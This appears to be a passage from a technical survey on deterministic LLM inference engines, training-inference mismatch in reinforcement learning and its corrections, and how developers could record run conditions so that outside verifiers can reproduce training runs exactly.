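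Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, so it cannot yet generate rollouts for a model like Qwen3-235B. It is also slower than the default engines because its kernels have to be invariant. LLM-42 and CoRun try to avoid that slowdown by keeping the standard kernels. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, so their results are repeatable if the engine keeps the total batch size fixed.

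### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then checks them in a pass of fixed shape. The engine first processes the prompt separately from other requests, so the first token, T₀, is repeatable. If the checking window is four tokens long, the engine then generates three candidate tokens in whatever batch is running.

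Next, the engine feeds T₀ and the three candidates through the model in one pass. The model picks a token after each of these four, which gives T₁ to T₄. If the candidates match T₁, T₂ and T₃, the engine keeps them all and adds T₄ as an extra token. If the first candidate matches T₁ but the second differs from T₂, the engine keeps T₁ and T₂, discards the remaining candidates and resumes from T₂.

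The engine also replaces the keys and values from decode with those from the checking pass, even when all the tokens match. Otherwise, small differences in the cache could change a later token. At the end of a response, the engine adds dummy tokens to keep the window at its full size. Every pass confirms at least one new token, so generation always moves forward.

Ordinary speculative decoding usually proposes two to eight tokens at a time, because its draft model often predicts the wrong token. LLM-42's candidates come from the same model that checks them, and mismatches arise only from rounding, so its windows can hold 32 to 64 tokens. Longer windows use the chip more efficiently, and checking time fell from 0.75 milliseconds per token in the smallest windows to 0.05 in windows of 512. But an early mismatch in a long window wastes more work. The engine recomputed about 7% of tokens with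 windows of 32 and 46% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short windows from several requests in one pass, for example eight windows of 32 tokens.

An outside verifier should be able to check the final text without repeating the fast phase. The checking pass chose every token after the first, so the verifier could run the recorded text through passes of the same shape and look for exact agreement. Rollbacks may have put the original window boundaries in different places, but this shouldn't matter if the kernels are position-invariant.

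LLM-42 cannot reuse stored context across requests or across the turns of a conversation, because its prefill and decode round differently. In reinforcement learning, it would have to process the same prompt separately for each of eight rollouts. It would also have to prefill an agent's whole history again after every tool call.

### Running every decode step in the same shape

CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, fixes the shape before the computation, so it doesn't need to check or roll back anything. It processes each prompt alone and at its natural length. The engine splits long prompts into fixed chunks and processes them one after another before admitting the next prompt. The shapes in prefill therefore depend only on the prompt.

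CoRun always runs decode with a batch of 256. If 90 rollouts are active, the other 166 slots hold padding. Standard matrix multiplication and normalization kernels then get inputs of the same shape at every step, and a rollout can move to a different slot without changing its numbers. Contexts still differ in length, so CoRun also stops the attention kernel from splitting them during decode. It adds results from different chips in a fixed order and ties the random numbers to each request instead of its slot.

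Running out of memory could still force the engine to pause a rollout and recompute it. CoRun avoids this by starting a request only if there is enough memory for the longest response allowed.

Zhao and colleagues prove by induction that a request's output does not depend on its neighbours, its slot or the order of arrival. Their experimental test is fairly weak because it covers at most 256 positions per model. For each of three large models, they ran 32 prompts alone and then together, generating at most eight tokens per prompt. The tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly.

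The proof assumes that every kernel is position-invariant, and the Gemma results suggest how that could fail. If the attention kernel changes its method when one context in the batch exceeds the sliding window, fixing the batch size at 256 does not help, because context lengths still vary. The guarantee also does not cover reuse of stored context, which would change the shape of a prompt's prefill. A verifier would have to use the same padded batch size as the developer, but could fill the spare slots with other rollouts to check.

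CoRun works best when the batch is full. With one active request, its throughput fell roughly in proportion to the padded size, and with more than 64 slots it was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Its gains were smallest on BurstGPT, a set of requests based on real traffic, where a single long response was still running at the end. Zhao and colleagues recommend CoRun for reinforcement learning, but rollouts also often end with a few very long responses. The developer could set a smaller maximum batch, but more rollouts would then wait at the start.

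The two teams report different results for LLM-42 when every request must be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their offline workloads, where it was 6% slower. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it was slower than both CoRun and the batch-invariant baseline. With 256 requests and windows of 64 tokens, an average of four windows needed checking at each decode step.

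The two teams also measured different amounts of wasted work. In Gond and colleagues' offline tests, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that it rejected 18% of candidates with Qwen3-8B, 24% with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that rounding sometimes sends a token to different experts, which would be consistent with routers amplifying small differences.

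Reinforcement learning would normally need determinism for every rollout, because the verifier chooses which rollouts to check after they are generated. A developer who knew the choice in advance could generate only those rollouts honestly. LLM-42's main advantage is that requests that don't need determinism avoid most of the overhead, so that advantage is of little use here.

### What deterministic generation costs

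Published estimates of the slowdown from deterministic serving range from under 5% extra running time to more than four times the ordinary running time. The lowest comes from Thinking Machines Lab's May 2026 announcement of a model that listens and speaks in real time. *Interaction Models* reports an end-to-end overhead below 5% for the company's batch-invariant kernels. These kernels split attention at the same points in prefill and decode, for example every 4,096 tokens, and use a feature of NVIDIA's chip-to-chip links to add results from several chips in a repeatable way.

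The table converts the measurements into running time relative to the same engine's ordinary mode, where the sources allow it.

| Source and date | Model and hardware | What ran | Time relative to ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | First deterministic version of vLLM, 1,000 short responses | 2.1 times (55 s against 26 s) |
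| Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | The same with a better attention kernel | 1.6 times (42 s against 26 s) |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B, H200 | SGLang's deterministic mode, 256 requests | 1.34 times on average, range 1.24 to 1.46 |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | SGLang's deterministic mode, 4,096 requests | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
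| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | SGLang's deterministic mode, 11 requests | 2.2 times (415 tokens/s against 931) |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | LLM-42, 11 requests, one of them deterministic | 1.02 times (911 tokens/s against 931) |
| Thinking Machines Lab, May 2026 | TML-Interaction-Small (276 billion parameters), Blackwell chips | The company's own kernels | Under 1.05 times |
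| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Qwen3-235B, several GPUs | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 300 requests | 3.4 times (124 s against 37 s) |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Qwen3-235B, several GPUs | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, one decode step for 32 requests | 4.6 times (88.4 ms against 19.4 ms) |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Qwen3-235B, several GPUs | CoRun, one decode step for 32 requests | 1.7 times (32.6 ms against 19.4 ms) |
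| Qin and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama and Gemma models, H200 | Vosti, four requests at a time | Slower than ordinary mode, but 1.4 to 3.2 times the decode throughput of vLLM's batch-invariant mode |

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. LMSYS's 34% is extra time, whereas Gond and colleagues report a 56% loss of throughput for the batch of eleven, which means the work takes more than twice as long. For large batches, they found throughput losses of 24% to 36%, equivalent to 32% to 56% extra time, which overlaps with LMSYS's range of 24% to 46%.

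The eleven requests slowed down more because batch-invariant kernels are least efficient on small batches. Only one of the eleven needed determinism, but SGLang had to run all of them through the slow kernels. LLM-42 checked only that request and lost about 2% of its throughput.

Kernel quality probably explains more of the range than anything else. In the first Thinking Machines test, a better attention kernel alone removed 13 of the 29 extra seconds. LMSYS made its deterministic mode 2.8 times as fast with CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernel launches and replay them as one. vLLM's batch-invariant mode uses Triton kernels for matrix multiplication, the main source of added time in the decode step that Zhao and colleagues measured. Qin and colleagues attribute SGLang's better speed partly to DeepGEMM, the library that nearly matched cuBLAS in Xin and colleagues' measurements. Much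 of vLLM's slowdown may therefore come from its particular kernels rather than from batch invariance itself.

Vosti's lead over vLLM also depends on the workload. Vosti uses small tiles, which suit decode with few requests, while vLLM's larger tiles suit prefill. In a simulated agent workload with four concurrent sessions, where decode took over 90% of the time, Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The lead could well shrink with hundreds of rollouts in the batch, because large tiles would then contain less padding. SGLang's deterministic mode was faster than Vosti in the same tests, but it provides a weaker guarantee.

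Response times can overstate how much determinism slows training. When Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 12 requests a second, its deterministic mode more than doubled the median response time, from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests a second, it nearly quadrupled it, from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, because the slower engine could not keep up and requests queued. A training step starts with a fixed set of prompts, so the time to finish the whole set matters more than the wait for each response.

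Thinking Machines Lab does not publish the timings behind its 5% figure or specify which workload it covers. The figure also includes an unrelated gain from new kernels for communication between chips, which were much faster than the old ones. For a while, the batch-invariant system as a whole was faster than its predecessor. The overhead of invariance alone may therefore exceed 5%. Like DeepSeek, the company also wrote kernels for its own models and chips, and a developer who relies on the public deterministic modes should expect considerably more overhead.

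None of LMSYS's speed tests reused stored context, even in ordinary mode. An ordinary engine can avoid much of the prefill by reusing context when eight rollouts share a long prompt, or when an agent returns to the same history dozens of times. A deterministic engine that has to give up this reuse would slow down by more than the 34% average in those tests.

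## Making the sampler and the trainer compute the same probabilities

A deterministic inference engine gives the same results from one run to the next, but each training step also passes the rollouts through the trainer. The trainer holds the same weights but runs different kernels, so it gives the same tokens slightly different probabilities. Researchers call this gap the training-inference mismatch.

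*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of the mismatch from a response that Qwen3-8B generated with greedy decoding. The inference engine produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". For the same text, the trainer computed nearly the same probabilities at most positions. After "states", however, the trainer's most probable token was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of 56%, so greedy decoding from the trainer's probabilities would have produced a different sentence. In a training run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small in every batch, but the difference for some tokens was close to 1, meaning that one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

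Training is on-policy when a model learns from its own samples. The mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities makes nominally on-policy training slightly off-policy, because the trainer updates one distribution using samples from another.

### The update with both policies named

A policy, in reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, write μ for the engine's policy and π for the trainer's. For a prompt x, a response y and weights θ, the update should follow the average

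E over y from π of [ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x, θ) ],

where A(y) is the advantage and ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more probable. But the trainer never generates anything. The responses come from the engine, so the software actually computes

E over y from μ of [ A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x, θ) ].

Suppose that at some position the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.50 each, while the engine gives them 0.52 and 0.48, and that both tokens lead to an advantage of +1, so there is no reason to prefer either. Each time the engine samples A, the update raises A's logit by 0.5, and each time it samples B, the update lowers A's logit by 0.5. With samples from the trainer's own policy, these changes would cancel on average. With the engine's samples, they leave an average increase of 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the trainer's probabilities move towards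 the engine's. If the advantage were −1, they would move away from the engine's.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this term the drift. Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove it, because that only makes the advantages average zero across all responses to the prompt. The expected advantage is still positive for a partial response that is likely to reach a correct answer and negative for one that has just gone wrong.

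In principle, an importance ratio fixes the problem exactly:

E over y from μ of [ π(y | x, θ) / μ(y | x, θ) · A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x, θ) ].

A response that the engine produces too often gets proportionally less weight. However, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% higher at every token, the product would be 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. A few responses could then dominate the update.

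### Which program's numbers a verifier needs

Many developers use each batch for several small updates and limit how far one batch can move the weights. For each token, the trainer divides the current probability by the probability from before the updates. If this ratio leaves a fixed range in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes the token's contribution to the update.

The old probability can come from either the trainer or the engine. In recomputation, the trainer calculates it by running the recorded tokens through the old weights. In bypass, the trainer uses the probability that the engine recorded during sampling.

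This choice can change the update even if everything else is the same. Suppose the ratio's permitted range is 0.8 to 1.2, the engine gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gives it 0.39, and the token's advantage is negative. With recomputation, the first ratio is 0.39/0.39 = 1, so the token contributes in full. With bypass, the first ratio is 0.39/0.50 = 0.78, which is below the permitted range, so the token contributes nothing.

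A verifier who repeats the update must therefore know which probabilities the developer used. With recomputation, the verifier can calculate them from the old weights and the tokens. With bypass, the engine's probabilities are part of the training data, and a developer could falsify some of them to increase or remove chosen tokens' effect on the update, so the verifier has to check them against the engine.

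The record can also be wrong by accident. Li, Zhou and Lan point out that an engine using top-p may report a token's probability from before the filter instead of the probability with which it drew the token. Software that saves a rollout as text and tokenizes it again may produce a different sequence. The developer should save the token IDs and the probabilities the sampler used.

If the inference engine and the trainer are each deterministic, a run can be repeated exactly even when they compute different probabilities, because the difference between them repeats too. LMSYS got identical curves from two independent training runs of Qwen3-8B in September 2025. vLLM's *Reproducibility* lists the settings for bitwise repetition with vLLM and Megatron on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, including removing FlashAttention-3 and fixing the all-reduce algorithm.

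If the trainer's probabilities match the engine's bit for bit, verification takes less work, because a verifier can re-score the recorded tokens with the trainer and require exact agreement with the engine's record. The choice between recomputation and bypass also no longer matters. Developers may build such systems even if no verifier asks for them, because the mismatch can ruin their training runs.

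### Runs that collapsed

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab reported an early example of this. Their run collapsed when they did not correct for the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. In a run where the two were bitwise identical, the divergence between them stayed at zero.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* (May 2026) tested the effect in more detail. It introduced VeXact, a small inference engine that uses the same model code and batch-invariant kernels as the trainer, and compared it with ordinary vLLM. The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes a single update from each batch, so clipping could not hide or distort the effect.

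The larger of the two models was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model trained on mathematics problems using 64 H100s. With vLLM, the model improved at first but deteriorated after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME 2024 score to 0.534.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, the group-relative method, which makes several clipped updates from each batch. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with two other random seeds, another model family and another set of problems.

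The two methods fail for different reasons. Recomputation takes the old probabilities from the trainer, although the inference engine drew the tokens, and this distorts the updates differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages. Estimates of the divergence between the old and new policies, the usual warning sign, stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Bypass uses the right old probabilities, but the update still improves the trainer's version of the model, and the improvement may not carry over to the engine. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

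Replacing vLLM with VeXact changes the kernels as well as the mismatch, but an experiment in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) makes it unlikely that vLLM's kernels are simply worse for training. The experiment's engine and trainer could each run in compiled mode, which fuses operations, or in eager mode, which runs them one by one. Training was stable when both used the same mode, whether compiled or eager, and collapsed in both mixed cases, so the instability came from combining the modes rather than from either mode's arithmetic.

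How soon the mismatch harms a run varies widely. Jiang's *IsoExec* describes a run by the company Fireworks with the model GLM-5.2, in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. The divergence between engine and trainer in that run was about 0.013, roughly twenty times the starting level in Ke and colleagues' models. Jiang's own 50-step comparison found no meaningful gain in reward from removing the mismatch, which is unsurprising if an ordinary run can look healthy for 280 steps.

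The mismatch also depends on how the model is trained. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and found that smaller updates suppressed the growing mismatch at around 3,000 steps. They conclude that the mismatch is not just static noise from limited precision, and propose scheduling the learning rate to fix it. Li, Zhou and Lan found that the numerical part of the gap stayed roughly constant, but they trained for only 40 steps. The two results are compatible if rounding differences start small and grow as training moves the weights into a region where the model is more sensitive to them. In that case, a verifier could not assume that benign noise measured at the start of a run would be the same at the end.

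### Correcting for the mismatch

The most common remedies leave the sampler and trainer unchanged and adjust the update. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by min(π/μ, C), where π is the trainer's probability for the token, μ is the sampler's, and C is a fixed cap such as 2. Masked importance sampling uses the full ratio up to C and drops anything above it. Both methods introduce some bias but keep a few extreme ratios from dominating the update. Qi and colleagues estimate that common implementations add about 25% to the computation needed for training, because they need an extra pass to get the trainer's old probabilities.

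A fixed cap treats confident and unconfident tokens differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show this by writing the ratio as

π/μ = p + (1 − p)·d,

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and d is the trainer's odds for it, p/(1 − p), divided by the engine's. They found that the distribution of d hardly depends on p. If d is 2, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. The same disagreement can therefore trigger the cap at an uncertain choice and pass unnoticed at a confident one. Their method caps d instead, and had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

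They also show why some cap is necessary. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, d had such extreme values that their upper bound on the error was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as with no correction.

Score centering removes the drift directly by subtracting the average push under the engine's probabilities, which is the leftover 0.02 in the two-token example. Li, Zhou and Lan tested it on number puzzles. With a sampler whose weights were compressed to 8 bits, the model reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as with on-policy training, compared with 26.4% for the uncorrected update. Although score centering corrected these rounding differences, it may not suit a sampler with old weights. When the sampler still had the weights from the start of the run, accuracy was only 12.2% with score centering alone and 32.0% when it was combined with importance sampling.

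In routing replay, the trainer uses the experts that the engine recorded for each token. This halved the divergence in Ma and colleagues' experiment with a mixture-of-experts model. The method targets the largest disagreements, since Yu and colleagues found that extreme values of d became more common as the two programs used different experts in more layers.

In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to the logits and the hidden states, the internal values passed between layers. The trainer replaces its own values with the engine's recorded ones during the forward pass but calculates the derivatives with its own code. They argue that people will eventually use the sampler, so training should improve the sampler and treat the trainer as a tool for estimating derivatives. After 600 steps on a puzzle game with a heavily compressed sampler, their full method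 scored 55.9%, against 45.6% for score centering. They also prove that score centering over the whole vocabulary has the same effect as replaying only the logits.

Well-chosen corrections can work about as well as removing the mismatch. In the VeXact study, truncating token ratios and rejecting whole responses with too much mismatch came close to the exact engine's results. But the researchers had the exact engine to compare with, and without it, developers have to find the thresholds by trial and error.

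Most of these corrections make a verifier's work harder, because the update now depends on the engine's probabilities as well as the trainer's, and on the exact cap or rejection rule. Masking also makes a token's weight drop abruptly to zero when its ratio exceeds C. If C is 2 and the developer's ratio is 1.999, the token counts with almost double weight, while a verifier whose replay gives 2.001 drops it completely. Truncation would give the token a weight of about 2 in both cases. When the rule rejects whole responses, a tiny difference near the threshold can remove thousands of tokens from the update.

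Routing replay is the exception, because a verifier who has the recorded experts can force the same routing when re-scoring a rollout, which avoids the largest numerical jumps in mixture-of-experts models. For a model with 48 expert layers that uses eight experts per token, the record holds 384 expert numbers per token, or about 4 megabytes for a 10,000-token rollout at one byte each. The verifier would still have to check that the router could plausibly have chosen those experts. Recording all hidden states would give the verifier far more to check, but for a model with 36 layers and 2,560 values per layer, the hidden states for a rollout of the same length would take 1.8 gigabytes.

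### More precision and aligned rounding

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the number format. They switched both the sampler and the trainer from BF16 to FP16, whose three extra mantissa bits make rounding errors about eight times smaller. FP16 covers a narrower range, so very small derivatives can round to zero. Standard training software prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before calculating the derivatives, then dividing the derivatives by the same factor.

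Training was more stable in FP16 with several algorithms and model families, including a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model. The benefit does not seem to come from the model itself performing better in FP16. Before any training, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and changed only where the trainer rounds. Two programs that both use BF16 can get different results if they round at different points. Suppose one operation produces 1.0035 and the next multiplies it by 3. If the two run as separate kernels, the program stores 1.0035 in BF16, which rounds it to 1, and the result is 3. A fused kernel keeps the intermediate value in FP32, gets 3.0105, and rounds that to 3.016.

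Ke and colleagues compared the operations in vLLM and in the trainer and found three places where this happened. The most important was RoPE, which encodes each token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. They made the trainer keep FP32 values inside that step, as vLLM already did. All four models they tested had collapsed with the default settings, and none collapsed with this one change, which made the training computation take 0.9% to 2% longer.

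The change to RoPE shrank the mismatch itself only modestly, reducing the divergence by 22%, 3% and 9% in the three models measured at fixed weights. So stability depends on more than the size of the differences. Ke and colleagues found that the values at these three places are distributed unevenly between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Rounding may therefore push them in a consistent direction, and training could amplify that bias, whereas errors in random directions would tend to cancel.

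A fix that prevents collapse with 2% overhead may be enough for a developer. It helps a verifier very little, because the two programs still disagree and any comparison between them still needs a tolerance. FP16 helps a verifier more because it shrinks the benign noise, but it does not guarantee identical results either. A developer's interest in stable training therefore does not necessarily lead to the exact agreement a verifier would like.

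### Bitwise-consistent training

The trainer and the inference engine agree in every bit only if everything that affects rounding matches. Their kernels must be batch-invariant, because the two programs process tokens in very different batches, and both programs must use the same kernels or equivalent ones.

In November 2025, the vLLM team and the team behind TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library, published an open-source example called *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*. They checked every kernel call in the forward pass and imported vLLM's own operations into the trainer. Inference kernels have no backward pass, so the teams wrote one for each operation. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The divergence between the sampler and the trainer was exactly zero throughout, and the model reached a higher reward within 100 steps than it did with mismatched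 kernels. The engine and the trainer took turns on a single machine, which large runs seldom do. The teams also still had two copies of the model's code, and any small change to one could break the match.

Large runs often divide the model differently for generation and for training. To handle this, Zhang, Ding and colleagues put their tree-based kernels, which give the same result on any power-of-two number of chips, into both vLLM and FSDP, a PyTorch system for training across many chips. This reduced the divergence between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities to zero, and they also report higher rewards than with batch-invariant kernels alone.

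IsoExec, which Jiang and the team behind the training framework SkyRL released in August 2026, specifies the alignment in a written contract. For each part of the model, the contract lists the kernels to use in the trainer, in prefill and in decode, along with every setting that can affect rounding, such as the number of pieces in a split sum. Each program calculates a hash of these choices, and the software compares the hashes. It also checks which kernels are installed, and will not run if nobody has shown that the results stay the same with the number of chips in use. A verifier could use such a contract as a list of the conditions to reproduce, although a matching hash from the developer's own machine proves only that the developer's two programs match each other.

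Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model in Jiang's main test, poses an extra problem because some of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that condenses the earlier text into a running state. In decode, the engine updates this state one token at a time, while trainers normally process whole chunks of tokens with a formula that is mathematically equivalent but rounds differently. The TorchTitan team had made the two agree by using the token-by-token method for every forward computation, which slowed mathematics tasks by a factor of two to three and an agent task by about five. IsoExec first computes the state at the start of every chunk and then runs the token-by-token method in all the chunks at once. During decode, the engine resets its state to the matching value at each chunk boundary. With IsoExec, the Gated DeltaNet layers take 1.43 times as long in the trainer as with ordinary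 kernels, compared with 4.42 times for the fully sequential method.

In October 2026, vLLM extended exact agreement to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much more complex model than Qwen3 1.7B. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that the engine and the trainer gave every sampled token the same log-probability, bit for bit, while still using fast kernels. They now have an AI agent align the engine and the trainer for each new model. By November, they had added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1, and support for one of AMD's chips.

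| System and date | Model | Cost relative to the ordinary system |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan, November 2025 | Qwen3 1.7B | Whole run 2.4 times slower |
| IsoExec (Jiang), August 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight H100s | Whole step 25% longer (1,534 s against 1,225 s); generation 31% longer, training 19% longer |
| vLLM, October 2026 (Shen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rollout throughput 8.7% lower |
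| vLLM, November 2026 (Shen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Rollout step within 10% of the fast version |

The slowdown has shrunk a great deal in a year, but the last two rows of the table cover only generation, and the models differ. DeepSeek designed its V4 kernels to be batch-invariant, which may have made it easier to match the sampler and trainer for that model than for most. The first version with TorchTitan was slow partly because it didn't use compilation.

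All these measurements come from synchronous training, in which the engine waits for each update. Asynchronous training is faster because the engine keeps generating while the trainer works, but many rollouts then come from older weights. Li, Zhou and Lan split the resulting gap for each token into two parts:

log π_new − log μ_old = (log π_new − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ_old).

The first part comes from the change in the weights and the second from the different arithmetic. Bitwise agreement makes the second part zero. A verifier that has the older weights can then use the trainer's code to check the engine's recorded probabilities exactly, even if the rollout was several versions out of date when the trainer used it.

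Shen and colleagues argue that aligning the kernels also makes it easier to correct for older weights. They reason that the effect of older weights changes smoothly, so a plain importance ratio can correct it, whereas differences between kernels fluctuate. With aligned kernels and no cap on the ratio, their method trained stably for 20,000 updates and learned from rollouts up to 64 versions old. Its training steps had 2.4 times the throughput of synchronous training with the same kernels, a gain that far outweighs the slowdown from alignment. In Li, Zhou and Lan's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, which updated the sampler only every 64 steps, importance sampling began to fail at step 11. They did not align the kernels, but they also capped the ratio at 2, and the learning rates may have differed, so it is unclear how much of the contrast is due to alignment.

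Google's engineers have reached bitwise agreement on 64 TPU v5p chips, as Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*. They calculate each sampled token's log-probability in decode, in the engine's prefill and in the trainer, then compare the results. A mismatch between decode and prefill comes from within the engine, while one between prefill and the trainer comes from a difference between the two programs. To make all three match, they fix the order of addition within and between chips, reuse the engine's prefill computation as the trainer's forward pass, and use the same code to turn logits into log-probabilities. They also keep the original token numbers when an agent's episode continues after a tool call. Vosti guarantees agreement between decode and prefill on a single GPU, while Google's system achieves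 it across dozens of chips during training.

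## Recording the conditions of a run and reproducing them later

A developer who doesn't want to change its kernels can record the conditions that determined their rounding, so that a verifier can recreate them later. This works because most ordinary inference kernels are deterministic, as Cankaya found in repeated runs. The developer keeps its full speed, and the verifier does the extra work of repeating a sample of the run.

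### What the developer has to record

Cankaya lists five conditions that a verifier needs in order to reproduce inference on NVIDIA chips exactly, provided that no kernel uses atomic additions.

| Condition | What to record | When it changes during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The exact model, such as A100 or H100 | Rarely |
| Weights | Every value, in the number format the engine used | After every update |
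| Parallel layout | How the model is divided among chips, separately for prefill and decode | Rarely |
| Software | Versions of CUDA, PyTorch, and the attention and quantization libraries, plus any custom kernels | When the developer updates the engine |
| Batch size | The number of requests in each forward pass | Whenever a rollout starts or finishes |

Recording only the chip's generation is not enough to reproduce a run. In Cankaya's tests, an A100 and an A40 gave different results although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, while an H100 and an H200 gave identical results.

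Recording the batch size adds only one integer per forward pass, shared by all the rollouts in the batch. The weights take far more space. An 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 occupies 16 GB, so saving every version from a run of 1,000 steps would take 16 TB. The developer could save fewer versions if the verifier could repeat the updates between them bit for bit.

Engines often process the prompt of a new request in the same pass as the next tokens of older ones. Cankaya adds that the developer must in that case also record which requests were in prefill, which were in decode, and how long each sequence was. Lengths can matter in pure decode too, because some attention kernels change their method according to the context lengths in the batch, so it is safer to log lengths in every pass. The log can be small because each rollout grows by one token per pass in ordinary decode. It only has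 to include when each rollout joined and left the batch, and its length when it joined.

Cankaya's list covers the arithmetic but not the sampling, so the developer also has to record the seed, the temperature, the filters and the sampler's version. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the state of the cache to what must be recorded. In its tests of Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, reusing stored context changed the text for about 52% of prompts, and switching attention libraries changed it for 55%. Repeated runs with the same library differed on less than 1% of prompts.

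Turning the cache off may be easier than recording its state. In a test with reinforcement-learning rollouts, *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that the cache gave almost no gain in speed when the engine processed identical prompts together in one batch. The gain was 40% when a prompt of about 1,500 tokens was repeated in later batches, so the speed lost by turning the cache off depends on how the developer schedules its rollouts.

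### One hash for a whole rollout

The verifier also needs a record of the original run to compare with its replay. The tokens alone are weak evidence of the conditions, because most rounding differences do not change any token. The internal values would be strong evidence, but a 10,000-token rollout can produce gigabytes of them.

Cankaya proposes hashing a single result from late in the computation, such as the hidden state of the last token in the last layer. A hidden state with 2,560 values takes about 5 kilobytes in BF16, while a typical hash takes 32 bytes. The last token attends to every earlier token in every layer, so an early change in rounding will usually change the final state and its hash.

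The hash can miss a difference, because rounding occasionally erases it before it reaches the last token's state. The hash also does not cover the last layer's outputs for earlier tokens, which never feed into that state but determined the probabilities the engine sampled from. A verifier who wants to check the sampling still has to compute the logits at each position and apply the recorded seed.

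A hash also doesn't show how large a mismatch is. One wrong bit changes it as completely as using a different model would, so the method works only if the replay is exact.

### Working out how a chip adds

A verifier with the same chips and software can rerun the computation under the recorded conditions, but one without them needs a program that imitates the chip. NVIDIA does not publish enough information to write such a program. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's documentation for the tensor cores: "the accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified". Researchers therefore feed the chip carefully chosen numbers and work out the rules from the results.

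Badash and colleagues do this with five kinds of test that multiply two 16 × 16 matrices. Each entry in the result is a running total plus 16 products.

To find the order of addition, they pick some of these 17 numbers and give them huge values that cancel out, such as 2²⁰ and −2²⁰. The rest get a tiny value, 2⁻²⁰. They then repeat the calculation with the huge values replaced by zeros. If the chip adds the huge values together before adding any tiny ones, they cancel and both calculations give the same result. If it adds a tiny value to a huge one, the tiny value is lost and the results differ.

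They tried every possible group. On Ampere chips, the only group of two or more numbers that passed was the running total and the first eight products. The chip must therefore add those nine numbers in one operation, then add the other eight products to the result. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 17 numbers at once.

To measure the internal precision, they had the chip compute 1 − 1 + 2⁻ᶜ for larger and larger c. Ampere returned 2⁻²⁴ when c was 24 and zero when c was 25. Hopper keeps one more bit. They then replaced the small term with 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴. The usual rule of rounding to the nearest value would have given 2 × 2⁻²⁴, but the chip returned 2⁻²⁴, so it cuts off the extra bits. The remaining tests show when the chip converts intermediate results to standard form and how it treats subnormal numbers, which are too close to zero for the format's full precision.

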